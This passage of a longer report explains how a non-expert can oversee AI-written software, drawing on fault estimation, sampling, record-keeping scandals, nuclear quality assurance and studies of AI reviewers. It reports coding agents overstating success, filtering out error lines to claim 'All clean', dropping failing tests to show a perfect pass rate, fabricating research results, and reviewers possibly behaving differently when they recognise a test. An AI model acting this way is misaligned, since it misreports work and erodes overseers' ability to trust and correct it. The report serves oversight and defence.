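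Two reviewers can provide an estimate without anyone planting faults. Biologists use the same idea to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then catch some more and estimate the total from the share that have tags. Researchers began applying this method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

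Suppose one reviewer finds 24 faults and another finds 20, and 12 faults are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 20, or 60 per cent. If the first reviewer finds 60 per cent of all faults, then 24 is 60 per cent of the total:

faults in total ≈ 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Together the reviewers found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 faults, so about 8 are unseen. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a formula for the margin of error in estimates like this. For the clinic, the formula gives a total between about 30 and 48. Since the reviewers already found 32 faults, between 0 and about 16 could still be unseen.

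*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies methods of this kind to deaths in Gaza, lists the simple version's assumptions. For software, they would be that nobody adds or repairs faults between the two reviews, every fault is equally easy to find, the reviewers' finds are independent, and nobody mistakes two different faults for the same one. The manager can enforce the first by freezing the system until both reports are in, but she cannot do much about the second and third. If the system also contains 20 security faults that neither reviewer knows how to spot, their lists will be the same and the estimate will still be 40 when the true number is 60. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software work does not fully meet the assumptions,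 so the method underestimates the remaining faults.

Song's trial with planted errors shows how large the underestimate can be with AI reviewers. Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the errors, so someone with only their two lists would have estimated 102 errors in total and concluded that 17 were still unseen. There were actually 65 errors that both models missed.

More reviewers help, but *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) used a related method that works with more people and estimates the total number of issues from how many only one or two reviewers raise. The reviewers of a typical scientific paper raised 27 different issues between them, about four in five of which were raised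 by only one reviewer. The estimated total was about 90 issues, of which a single reviewer raised about 6 per cent. These were criticisms, not proven faults, and a reviewer may leave out a point because it seems minor. AI reviewers may repeat each other more, since *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that pairs of reviews flagged as AI-written shared more criticisms than other pairs of reviews of the same paper.

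The manager can still treat a small overlap as a warning. If the two lists shared only 3 faults instead of 12, the estimate would be 160 faults, and she should not open the clinic's system based on those reviews. A large overlap is less informative, because the reviewers may both miss the same faults.

### Paying an expert to check a sample

She can also hire an expert to examine a random sample of the work. Suppose the expert checks 60 items and finds nothing wrong. If 5 per cent of all the items were faulty, the chance of this would be:

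0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

If the expert checks 60 items and finds no faults, the manager can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all the items are faulty. Dividing three by the number of items checked gives nearly the same limit. If the expert finds one faulty item in the 60, the limit rises to about 8 per cent.

The expert can also miss faults. If they overlook a quarter of the faulty items they examine, their review can only support a limit of about 6.5 per cent. The sample also has to be random, so the manager should draw it herself, for instance by having a spreadsheet pick record numbers, rather than let the agent suggest which records to look at.

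With a limit of 5 per cent, up to 200 of the 4,000 patient records that the agent moved could be wrong. A sample of 60 has only a 1.5 per cent chance of including the one record with a missing allergy. No sample of records would reveal the missing encryption key, because the key isn't one of the records. The expert should individually check anything that could do that much damage, and sample the rest.

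*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) describes an estimate that gives more weight to the faults users are likely to meet. If the receptionists make 200 practice bookings and 6 different faults each turn up exactly once, the chance that the next booking hits an unseen fault is about 6 in 200, or 3 per cent. In the paper's simulations, the average estimate was never below the true figure. The receptionists can make this estimate without an expert, but only for faults they would notice, and only if the practice bookings resemble real ones. It doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker uses the system differently from a receptionist.

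### How much AI reviewers catch

Several studies from 2026 tested AI reviewers on real faults that people had already found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected 1,800 review tasks from public and company software. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had found before adding a change to the main program and 64.2 per cent of those they had found only afterwards. The researchers counted a bug as caught only if it appeared among the reviewer's top five comments. Bugs were harder to detect if they were less severe or required understanding several distant parts of the program.

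Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures in *CR-Bench-v2*. They turned known problems in public software into review tasks and used three language models to judge the reviews. The strongest reviewers detected about a third of the faults, while the commercial product Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1 per cent.

The two studies used different faults and scoring methods, so a buyer cannot assume either catch rate would hold in a clinic. In a system with 100 faults, the best reviewers would miss about 20 at the higher rate and about 67 at the lower one. Both rates may also be too high for latent defects, because the tests cannot include faults that nobody has found. Much of the software is also public, so a model may have been trained on some of the faults and their repairs.

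A reviewer can also find a fault and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models plausible but wrong repairs to review. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong repairs, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. It may have treated the broken behaviour as outside the user's request. If the manager looked only at the verdicts, she would count all 28 as misses and never learn about the 16 faults the model had described. She should send every fault a reviewer names to an engineer, whatever the verdict.

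In the same study, a demonstration did not always prove that a repair was faulty. Of 232 reviews that rejected a repair, 216 gave a concrete input and its result, or a command and its output. Some of the 232 were still false alarms. Most of these objected to real behaviour that the official repair shared, so the project's programmers had evidently accepted it. The manager could decide such a case only if it concerned how the clinic works.

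### When the checker knows it is a test

Trades differ in how thoroughly they measure their checkers' performance. In the United States, ultrasonic inspectors at nuclear plants have to pass a performance demonstration under Appendix VIII of ASME's Section XI. They examine test pieces without knowing where any flaws are, and have to find enough of the flaws without too many false alarms. Some other qualifications measure less. One described in a report published by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority shows that a defect would produce a strong enough signal, but does not measure how often inspectors would notice it.

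But candidates know they are taking a test, and inspectors can do much worse on real work. In 2012 a qualified ultrasonic inspection at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia missed two cracks that ran all the way through a weld. Workers discovered them while machining the weld for a modification. A second inspection then found three more that went at least halfway through. *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge* (McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic, 2016) reports that investigators blamed inadequate training and oversight. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, inspectors at two other plants missed flaws that were clearly visible when people rechecked the recorded data. At one of these plants, Shearon Harris, the two analysts had worked 24 and 17 days without a day off.

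Tiredness explains only part of the difference. McGrath and colleagues note that detection also depends on how likely a defect is. Inspectors expect flaws in an examination but may see only sound welds all week on a real site. Job-specific training helps, and in one trial it more than doubled the detection of complex defects in some cases.

Airports try to measure screeners under working conditions. The X-ray machine can add a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns that the picture was fake only after responding to it or missing it. Medical and chemical laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends every laboratory a sample whose contents the organiser knows and compares the answers. A laboratory that recognises the sample as a test may give it to its best technician or measure it twice, so a disguised sample better measures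 the laboratory's everyday work.

An AI reviewer may also recognise a test, since a small program with twenty serious faults and a patient called "Test Test" does not look like ordinary work. It might then search more carefully than usual, or report more problems because it expects to find some. Either would make its detection rate misleading.

The clinic could check for this by running the test twice. The engineer would first give the reviewer an obvious test with 20 faults, then hide 20 similar faults among several months of ordinary change requests, using realistic invented patients. If the reviewer found 18 faults in the obvious test but only 9 of the hidden ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the manager should plan around the lower figure. She does not need to know whether the reviewer recognised the obvious test or just does worse on longer, messier work.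 The engineer has to remove every hidden fault before release, so the requests that contain them need their own hold point.

The manager can also check reviewers against real faults, which they can't recognise as tests. Whenever a fault is found after release, she can look up the review that approved the change and see whether it mentioned the problem. This might give her only five or ten cases a year, and it leaves out faults that are still hidden, but each case happened under the conditions she cares about.

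## Records, and controls that exist only on paper

When a fault turns up after release, the clinic manager can find the review that approved the faulty version only if someone recorded who reviewed which version, and when. Records let a supervisor who was not there connect a result to the person who did the work, the materials and procedure they used, and whoever checked it. The supervisor can do much of this without understanding the work, because it is mostly matching names, dates and numbers. However, a completed record does not prove that the work or check it describes was done.

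### From a bottle of tablets back to the factory

Suppose a pharmacist opens a bottle and finds discoloured tablets. The lot number on the label identifies the batch. A US rule, 21 CFR 211.188, requires the manufacturer to keep a record of each batch showing which lots of ingredients went in and how much of each, which main equipment the staff used, what the laboratory found, and who performed and who checked each significant step. The manufacturer can follow a suspect ingredient back to the supplier's certificate, then forward to every other batch that contains it. This ability to follow an item through its history is called traceability.

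Other records cover how the tablets age. To justify the expiry date, the manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them after, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. A clerk who knows no chemistry could check that each of these stability tests has a result, a signature and a date in the right month. That check would not have caught the problem at Ranbaxy, an Indian company that sold generic medicines in the United States.

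### The refrigerators at Paonta Sahib

In February 2006, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India. They found hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators, where staff kept them after removing them from the storage chamber until they were tested. The logbooks did not show which samples were there, for how long, or why. Medicines generally break down more slowly in the cold, so a refrigerated sample may do better in the test than one kept at the temperature the study required.

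Three years later, FDA (2009) wrote to Ranbaxy about problems found since then. The company had reported doing tests at the required intervals but had done some of them months late. It had sometimes done the 3-, 6-, 9- and 12-month tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. The company's own audit checked 171 test reports on refrigerated samples and found wrong dates in all of them. It also found 122 instances of staff copying results incorrectly from the raw data.

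In March 2008, investigators inspected a second unit nearby. Its batch records had manufacturing steps marked as performed or verified with the signatures or initials of employees who had not been in the building on the dates shown. In a warning letter, FDA treated the unit as part of the same factory and its violations as a sign that the earlier problems were continuing.

Ranbaxy's corrections were unreliable too. In 2007 it submitted two sets of corrected reports for the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. One set noted that samples had spent up to 116 days in the refrigerator, while the other did not mention refrigeration. Some test dates and results also differed. According to both sets, three people had prepared, checked and approved them.

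No one could have learned about the refrigerators from the original applications, because the reports gave the dates and storage conditions that the study plan required. The investigators found the problem by checking the samples and then the logbook. The paperwork became more useful once there were two accounts of the same tests to compare.

False records do not prove that the tablets were bad. Ranbaxy's audit reported that all 129 refrigerated samples it checked were within their limits, although by then FDA had little reason to trust the company's audits. FDA generally stopped reviewing the science in applications that relied on the factory's data until it could determine whether the data were reliable. Under its policy, a company that wants to replace false data should normally submit a new application, not just a correction. FDA said in a press release that the factory had "falsified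 data and test results". FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a $500 million settlement in 2013 covering false statements to the agency and manufacturing violations.

### What regulators expect of a record

Medicines regulators summarise their rules for trustworthy records with the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Many add that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

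Original records matter because a clean copy may leave out whatever someone wanted to hide. At Wockhardt, another Indian manufacturer, an FDA investigator asked an employee to bring some documents from a waste area. The employee brought different ones and claimed there were no others. The investigator went back and found the originals in another bag, according to RAPS's *In Second Warning Letter to Wockhardt, FDA Alleges*.

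| A record should be | How a manufacturer broke the rule | How the clinic might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable to a person | Signatures of absent staff (Ranbaxy) | The agent and the engineer share a login |
| Contemporaneous, or made at the time | Tests dated months too early (Ranbaxy) | The agent fills in the test record at the end of the month |
| Original | Raw test data in a waste bag (Wockhardt) | The clinic keeps the agent's summary and deletes the test output |
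| Complete | Refrigerated samples missing from the logbook (Ranbaxy) | The log includes only successful backups |
| Consistent | Two corrected reports that disagree (Ranbaxy) | The tester signed for a different version from the one in use |

For electronic records, the US rule 21 CFR Part 11 also requires an audit trail, a log that the computer writes whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. If a technician changes a result from 9.1 to 8.9, the trail must keep the old value and the time of the change.

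The manager can enforce most of these rules, since she can see whether two people share a login. But a forged signature looks attributable. To catch one, she would have to compare the form with something the forger doesn't control, such as the building's door-entry log.

### Power's argument about auditing

A non-expert can check records much more easily than the work behind them, so she may end up checking only the records. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that whole societies had done something similar. From the early 1980s, auditing spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Power thought that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's system for monitoring itself instead of the work that the system was meant to monitor. Organisations then arranged their work to be easy to audit,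 which did not necessarily make it better. A hospital might, for example, document its hand-washing courses very well while nobody watched whether the staff washed their hands.

Power also thought this could suit both auditors and regulators. The public expects more assurance than an audit provides, so auditors can charge for the assurance people expect, and regulators can appear to have things under control. The Boeing inspector who confirmed that every rivet step had a signature, without looking at the aircraft, did the kind of check Power describes.

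Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*, replied that Power treated very different activities as one thing and offered little evidence. She cited a study of public management in eight countries which found that audit's role had declined. The study's researchers called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that it relied on cases that fitted and ignored the rest. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, had already accepted that many of the claims needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show the trend was not just British. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answered critics with a model of how the audit trail shapes an organisation.

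Maltby's best point is that many people, including investors and employees, would benefit from audits that worked, and Power hardly mentions them. Even an audit that a company pays for can expose problems. In 1997, an Ernst & Young audit revealed serious dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam.

The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports both. The auditors' reports were misleading under the old arrangement and far more truthful under the new one, which included repeat measurements by outside engineers. An audit can continue to reflect the actual work, but only if somebody keeps going back to check that work.

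### Agents' reports of their own work

AI agents usually finish a job with a report on what they did, and a non-expert may have little else to judge the work by. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with logs of the work. In 162 reports (37 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported.

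The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of these claims, the agent overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered only the old version. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or when it had taken them.

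A non-expert could catch some of the errors. An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14, and the user asked how that could be. A clinic manager would be less likely to question a status report of "deployed and healthy".

The sessions came from developers who agreed to share logs from public projects, so the clinic's rate could be higher or lower than 37 per cent. The figure also counts minor slips the same as serious errors.

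Agents that carry out scientific research have done worse in some tests. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80 per cent of the cases inspected contained made-up or invalid experimental results. In another study, most of 114 integrity failures involved work that the agent falsely claimed to have done, or numbers that contradicted its own records. However, most of this evidence relies on the judgement of experts or a single AI model, and researchers have rarely checked those judgements claim by claim.

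An honest report can also mislead someone who reads only the beginning. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved. In one, the agent began its message by saying it had written both functions, then mentioned that its own tests had failed because a software package was missing. The code passed none of the hidden tests.

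Developers report that newer models are more honest about their work. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, also finds that model more honest, especially when it works as an agent. But the tests are mostly the developer's own, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems with coding agents. That share could grow even if such reports were becoming rarer, as long as other problems were declining faster.

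### Why a log is better than a summary

A test program's log is better evidence than an agent's summary, provided the log is complete and the agent cannot alter it. The program prints "225 passed" because it has run the tests, while an agent can write "all tests passed" without running any.

Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the program had finished and changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error. The remaining line was genuine, but the agent had filtered out any lines reporting errors.

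The clinic's "backup completed" message has a different weakness because the agent wrote the program that prints it. The manager could ask an engineer to use the storage company's own log, which shows each file's arrival time and size, and to make sure the agent has no permission to edit it. That log would still not show whether anyone could restore the files.

She could also ask a second AI model to compare the agent's report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a tool that splits a report into separate claims and checks each one. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. When they gave the same model the logs and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. A non-expert would probably ask the simple question, so it would be worth having an engineer set up the claim-by-claim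 check.

### Counting what should be there

A log can be accurate and still have gaps. Suppose the clinic's agent reports at the end of a 30-day month that 27 backups succeeded and none failed. Nobody knows what happened on the other three nights, so the manager should count them as failures:

share passed = checks with a recorded pass ÷ checks expected

This gives 27 out of 30, or 90 per cent, where the agent's own count gives 27 out of 27. Without this rule, a broken alarm looks the same as a healthy system because neither sends any warnings. (This happened on the healthcare platform described later.)

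Someone other than the agent also has to decide beforehand how many checks to expect. If the agent removes 17 failing tests from a set of 58 and reports that the remaining 41 all passed, its pass rate is 100 per cent, although only 71 per cent of the original tests passed.

Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, apply similar rules to research papers they write with AI. They label an absent result as missing, not applicable, pending or invalid, and nobody may quietly change any of these to a pass. If a script crashes while reproducing a document, they cannot record "no difference found". If there is nothing to count, they record the rate as undefined, never as 100 per cent. The manager could use the "not applicable" label for a night when the clinic had planned no backup, but she should decide that in advance.

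Zhou and Yu studied only their own laboratory, with no comparison group, and do not claim that the rules improve the research. Their experience shows how much work such a system can take. In one version, both automated audits still passed after a single byte was changed in the last entry of a log, so they added a test that makes that change. They also needed seven rounds of review before collecting the results they would count. A small clinic that went this far might spend more time on its records than on its backups, which is close to what Power feared.

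### Going back to the thing itself

The manager can get much of the benefit by checking a few records against what they describe, and she should do this in both directions. Starting from the log, she can pick a night marked "backup completed" and have someone restore that file. Starting from the clinic, she can pick a patient who came in yesterday and look for the appointment in last night's backup. She needs the second check because she can't find something missing from a log by checking only what is in it. Ranbaxy's logbooks listed no refrigerated samples, so an investigator who started from them would have had none to look for.

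An engineer could likewise list every change to the clinic's live booking system over the past month, and the manager could match each one to a signed release. A change with no release lacks a required record, like a door plug opened without a removal record.

A small sample can expose a recurring problem if she repeats the check every month. Suppose three of the 30 backups recorded each month cannot be restored. If she picks five at random and has someone try to restore them, she has a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one bad backup that month. If the problem continues at the same rate, her chance of finding one within six months is about 97 per cent. She should choose the nights herself and not tell the agent which ones she chose until the test begins.

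## How much the supervisor must still know

Most of the evidence so far concerns one control at a time, but the clinic manager would have to run many together. Few people have studied whether someone without domain knowledge can do that, though one real case comes close to hers.

### A healthcare platform whose operator could not code

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an operator with no formal training in software who used AI agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. She could not have written it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and, where possible, compared her account with six months of project records.

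She did not plan her controls in advance. They grew by trial and error, and eventually each change went through these steps:

1. The coding agent rereads a rulebook, the current task list and notes on recurring procedures, because every session starts fresh.
2. The operator describes the feature she wants and approves or revises the agent's plan.
3. The agent writes the code, and the project's automated tests run.
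4. A second agent, which has not seen the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
5. The operator tries the feature on a private copy of the platform.
6. If she approves it, the change goes live.

She could also order wider audits by fresh agents. For difficult decisions, she asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question, and each answered without seeing the others' replies.

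The agents did the programming and most of the technical review, but she kept the decisions with lasting effects. Nothing went live and no lesson entered the rulebook without her approval. File permissions and the design of the system kept the agents from accessing the live data, so that limit did not depend on the agents following an instruction, as Jason Lemkin's limits had.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had specific failures recreated to confirm that the matching tests would catch them, a small-scale use of seeded faults.

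Her checks were fairly broad. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with four outside security references, including OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks and the US rules for protecting electronic health records. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82 per cent, although nobody had consulted the references while building the checks. An item counted as covered if a check addressed it, which doesn't show that the platform was secure. The references are also public, so the agents may have learned them in training and suggested the checks themselves. That would still be good news for a non-expert, but it would make the result weaker evidence of what she could have worked out alone.

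The main problem was that several checks gave misleading results.

| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Backup monitors | They confirmed that steps along the way had happened, not that a usable backup existed |
| An audit | It stopped running and reported no failure |
| A report of the pass rate | It counted only checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared |
| A monitor with power to make repairs | It mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform |

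All four concerned things the operator could not see by using the platform. Trying features on the private copy worked well for checking what she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. Similarly, someone using the clinic's booking system can see whether the calendar works but not whether the backups do.

The failures suggest four questions to ask about any check: whether it tests the outcome or a stand-in, whether there is proof that it ran, whether someone would notice a missing result, and what it can do if it is wrong. Anyone can ask these questions, but answering the first takes some knowledge of the work, such as knowing that a backup can finish every step and still be useless.

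Ferris and Bonilla conclude that the operator did not need to understand every decision in the code, but did need to know what each reviewer had looked at and what its report could support. That is much less than a programmer knows, but she developed her workflow partly through failures on a system that was in use, and the clinic manager would prefer to learn about the stand-in before the server fails.

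This is one case, and the operator helped create the platform and the controls being studied, which may have made the account too favourable. The study had no second platform with fewer controls for comparison, and nobody knows how many faults remain. The agents that reviewed the code were Claude models, like the one that wrote it, so they may have missed the same kinds of faults.

### A long protocol against a stronger model

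A more thorough procedure may not make up for a supervisor's lack of expertise. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) set out to show that a good review process could matter as much as the ability of the model that carries it out, but the results mostly went against this idea.

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed five files from AI agent software in two ways. Under a structured protocol, it had to examine design, security, ease of maintenance and how other code would use the file, then challenge its own findings. For the other review, it received a short request to find all design and security defects. A quality engineer had already read the files and recorded eight problems. The model fully identified two of them with the protocol and none with the short request.

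However, both reviews took place in the same AI session, and the grader knew which was which. Kwon repeated the test with separate sessions and a grader who did not know which review was which. Over three rounds, the protocol fully identified 6 of 24 and the short request 5 of 24, so the protocol's early advantage almost disappeared.

Kwon then fixed the design of a larger test before running it. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, each reviewed files with and without the protocol. The test covered 16 known problems and 184 reviews. The table shows how each change affected the share of problems found, in percentage points, with the range of uncertainty in brackets.

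| Change | Full matches only | Partial matches included |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol instead of one sentence | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) |
| Stronger model instead of weaker | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) |

When only full matches counted, the stronger model clearly helped and the protocol did not. The weaker model with the protocol found 23 points fewer than the stronger model with one sentence. But the main measure, chosen beforehand, also counted partial matches, and the verdict on it was "cannot decide". Kwon's decision rule had no verdict for a protocol that made the results worse.

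Another 184 reviews with older models also showed no benefit from the protocol. Kwon deserves credit for reporting these results in the same paper as the original claim, and they are more believable because Kwon designed the protocol.

These results are still weak evidence about human supervisors. The protocol was about 54 kilobytes long, roughly the length of a short thesis chapter, so its length may have caused the harm rather than its structure. Results differed between conditions on only about 12 of the 16 problems, and all the models came from one family. More importantly, Kwon tested instructions to a reviewer that nobody enforced and that provided no new evidence. In contrast, requiring somebody to restore a backup on a clean machine shows whether the backup can be restored, which the reviewer couldn't establish by reading.

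If the clinic manager can afford either a better reviewer or a longer checklist for her current one, the better reviewer looks like the safer choice.

A supervisor can still notice useful things in technical work without being able to do it. The quality engineer who recorded the eight problems was not an expert programmer. Three of the eight were in a document that broke off in the middle of a section, had inconsistent formatting, and contained placeholders that stopped its sample code from running. Every AI review in the first experiment and the repeat missed all three, although the comparison was not fair to the AI reviews because the engineer had written the list.

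### Utilities building their first nuclear plant

In the early 1980s, several nuclear plants under construction in the United States turned out to have serious quality problems. Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects such plants, to find out why. Altman, Ankrum and Brach (1984), in *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, reported the results of case studies of six projects and an outside firm's analysis of a seventh. (Engineers usually refer to this report by its number, NUREG-1055.)

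The owners were electric utilities. A utility building its first nuclear plant was in a position rather like the clinic manager's. It was responsible for the work, contractors did most of it, and federal rules required a formal quality programme. The utilities knew how to build coal, oil and gas plants, but this experience sometimes misled them, as when one chief executive called his first planned nuclear plant "just another tea kettle".

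Public Service of Indiana had overseen about twenty conventional plants when it began its Marble Hill nuclear plant in the 1970s. It managed the construction itself, although it had never done so on a nuclear project. The firm it hired for the concrete had worked on its conventional plants but had never been the main concrete contractor on a nuclear one.

From the start, there were many reports of faulty concrete. About a year after the NRC issued the construction permits, it found serious defects. A former worker then alleged that the contractor had patched some of them improperly. Independent inspectors found problems with the pipework too. After a larger inspection, the NRC stopped all safety-related work. It let the work resume in stages, each with a hold point, over nearly two and a half years.

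NRC's *Quality Assurance Case Study Working Paper* (1983) gives several reasons why the utility did not foresee this. It believed contractors who said that there were no major problems and that trouble with concrete was common on nuclear projects. It expected any serious fault to appear first at the plants a more experienced utility was building to the same design. Because the NRC's early findings concerned details, it also assumed that nothing larger was wrong. Its quality staff reported problems and asked for more people, but senior managers worried that the department was trying to build an "empire".

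The controls did produce warnings, but the managers who received them did not understand that repeated small faults meant the whole project was out of control. Ignorance may not be the only explanation, because Altman and colleagues found that cost and schedule pressure also weakened support for quality work at the troubled plants. Managers under such pressure can ignore a warning even when they understand it.

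The table compares four troubled plants with Palo Verde in Arizona, which the NRC chose as an apparently successful project by a first-time owner.

| Plant | Owner's first nuclear plant | Who took on an unfamiliar role | Did this contribute to serious quality problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble Hill | Yes | The owner and the main concrete contractor | Yes |
| South Texas | Yes | The firm that designed the plant and managed construction | Yes |
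| Zimmer | Yes | The firm that managed and carried out construction | Yes |
| Diablo Canyon | No | The owner, as designer and construction manager | No, the cause was poor control of design changes |
| Palo Verde | Yes | Nobody during construction | No serious problems found in construction |

Arizona Public Service, which owned Palo Verde, began by hiring a small group of people with nuclear experience. They studied what had gone wrong on other nuclear projects before deciding how to organise this one. The utility set up a separate division for the plant and hired one very experienced firm, Bechtel, to design it, manage its construction and build it. It also decided in advance which of Bechtel's documents its own people would review.

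The utility did less well when it began preparing to run the plant. It put an executive who had experience only with conventional plants in charge of operations, and Altman and colleagues think this contributed to start-up problems. The people who had made the construction a success could not make up for the missing knowledge of how to run the plant.

The study concluded that previous nuclear construction experience was "particularly helpful, although not mandatory" for an owner, provided that the rest of the team had enough and everyone stayed within their competence. But the owner could not hand over responsibility for supervising the project. Some managers had treated the quality programme as paperwork, and others had relied on it instead of doing their own job.

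Altman and colleagues also concluded that stricter rules for plant design would not have reduced the problems at any of the five plants that had worried Congress. The NRC's own inspectors had spent too much time on paperwork. According to a summary of a 1978 report by Congress's audit office, *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants*, contractors normally decided how to correct a fault, made the correction, and then inspected and accepted it themselves.

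The case studies have limits. The NRC looked at most of the known failures but only three of about sixty other projects, and it assumed those three were successes because nobody had found serious problems. The researchers also knew the outcomes when they looked for the causes. Experience was not enough on its own, since the Midland plant in Michigan had an experienced owner and an experienced contractor and still had serious problems.

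Palo Verde is more useful to the clinic manager than the general conclusion. Before she hires a supplier or starts using an AI agent, she could pay an engineer who is independent of whoever builds the system to spend a few days explaining how projects like hers usually fail.

### When the client does not know what to ask

Some people think that no arrangement of experts and controls can make up for an ignorant client. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument about handing alignment research to AI systems in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some drawn in green ink.

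Wentworth's post describes three problems that build on one another. The client may ask for the wrong thing or misunderstand the answer. She cannot tell an expert from a confident fraud, so she may hire the wrong one. She may not notice that the work has failed, and then she cannot improve it by trial and error. A better interface might help, but its designer has to know which mistakes it should prevent.

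The third problem is the most serious for process controls. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study improved her checks after discovering that they had failed. But if the clinic manager's backups have no usable key, she won't find out until she needs them.

A commenter, Jonathan Paulson, replied that this "proves way too much". He argued that people regularly pay others for mental work they could not do themselves, because it is often easier to become confident that work is right than to do it. No single person could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet both work.

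Wentworth answered that most successful cases have another explanation. The client could have done the work themselves, only wants it to look done, or is buying something fairly standard. With standard work, experts can often tell when other experts are getting it wrong. For example, a placebo easily fools patients, but doctors have some idea of which treatments should work. Process controls in the trades work in much the same way, since one expert's knowledge protects many clients who lack it.

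Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed that a non-expert can commission unusual work if she can easily tell whether it has succeeded, she can offer a credible reward for success, and someone is able to do it. A Tesla was hard to engineer, for example, but anyone could see that it needed no petrol. DirectedEvolution added that a non-expert could split a larger task into parts that meet these conditions.

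Splitting the task can itself require an expert, though. If the clinic manager tries to divide "keep attackers out" into parts she can verify, she will leave out the attacks she has never heard of.

A less extreme example is Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business and paid someone to write an app to track customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. Simon Fischer, another commenter, pointed out that you do not need to know how to code to notice that. Wentworth agreed, but replied that his uncle still could not tell in advance which developer would do better, and could not afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found a good one.

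Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the post and found it too dismissive. She argued that validating an idea is easier than producing it, and that marketplaces of ideas would not work otherwise. But she accepted that an AI system could deceive its users, and that even a system trained to explain itself well on familiar problems might not do so on a new one that nobody can test.

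The two sides partly agree. Wentworth does not claim that outsourcing always fails, and DirectedEvolution agrees that work nobody can verify cannot safely be outsourced. *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* likewise treats alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal methods as easier to evaluate than the rest. The remaining disagreement is about how much important work can be verified. The studies of security flaws suggest that much ordinary software work is hard for a non-expert to verify.

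Wentworth does not think the client has to become a complete expert. He expects partial knowledge to bring partial benefits, except where it makes someone overconfident. An afternoon spent learning how backups fail might protect the clinic manager more than another layer of review, as long as it does not leave her believing she understands security. Public Service of Indiana was at greater risk of such overconfidence than she is, because it had experience with about twenty conventional plants.

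### What rules expect supervisors to know

Professional rules rarely allow a complete non-expert to approve specialist work. They differ in whether the supervisor must know the field or only enough to use an expert properly.

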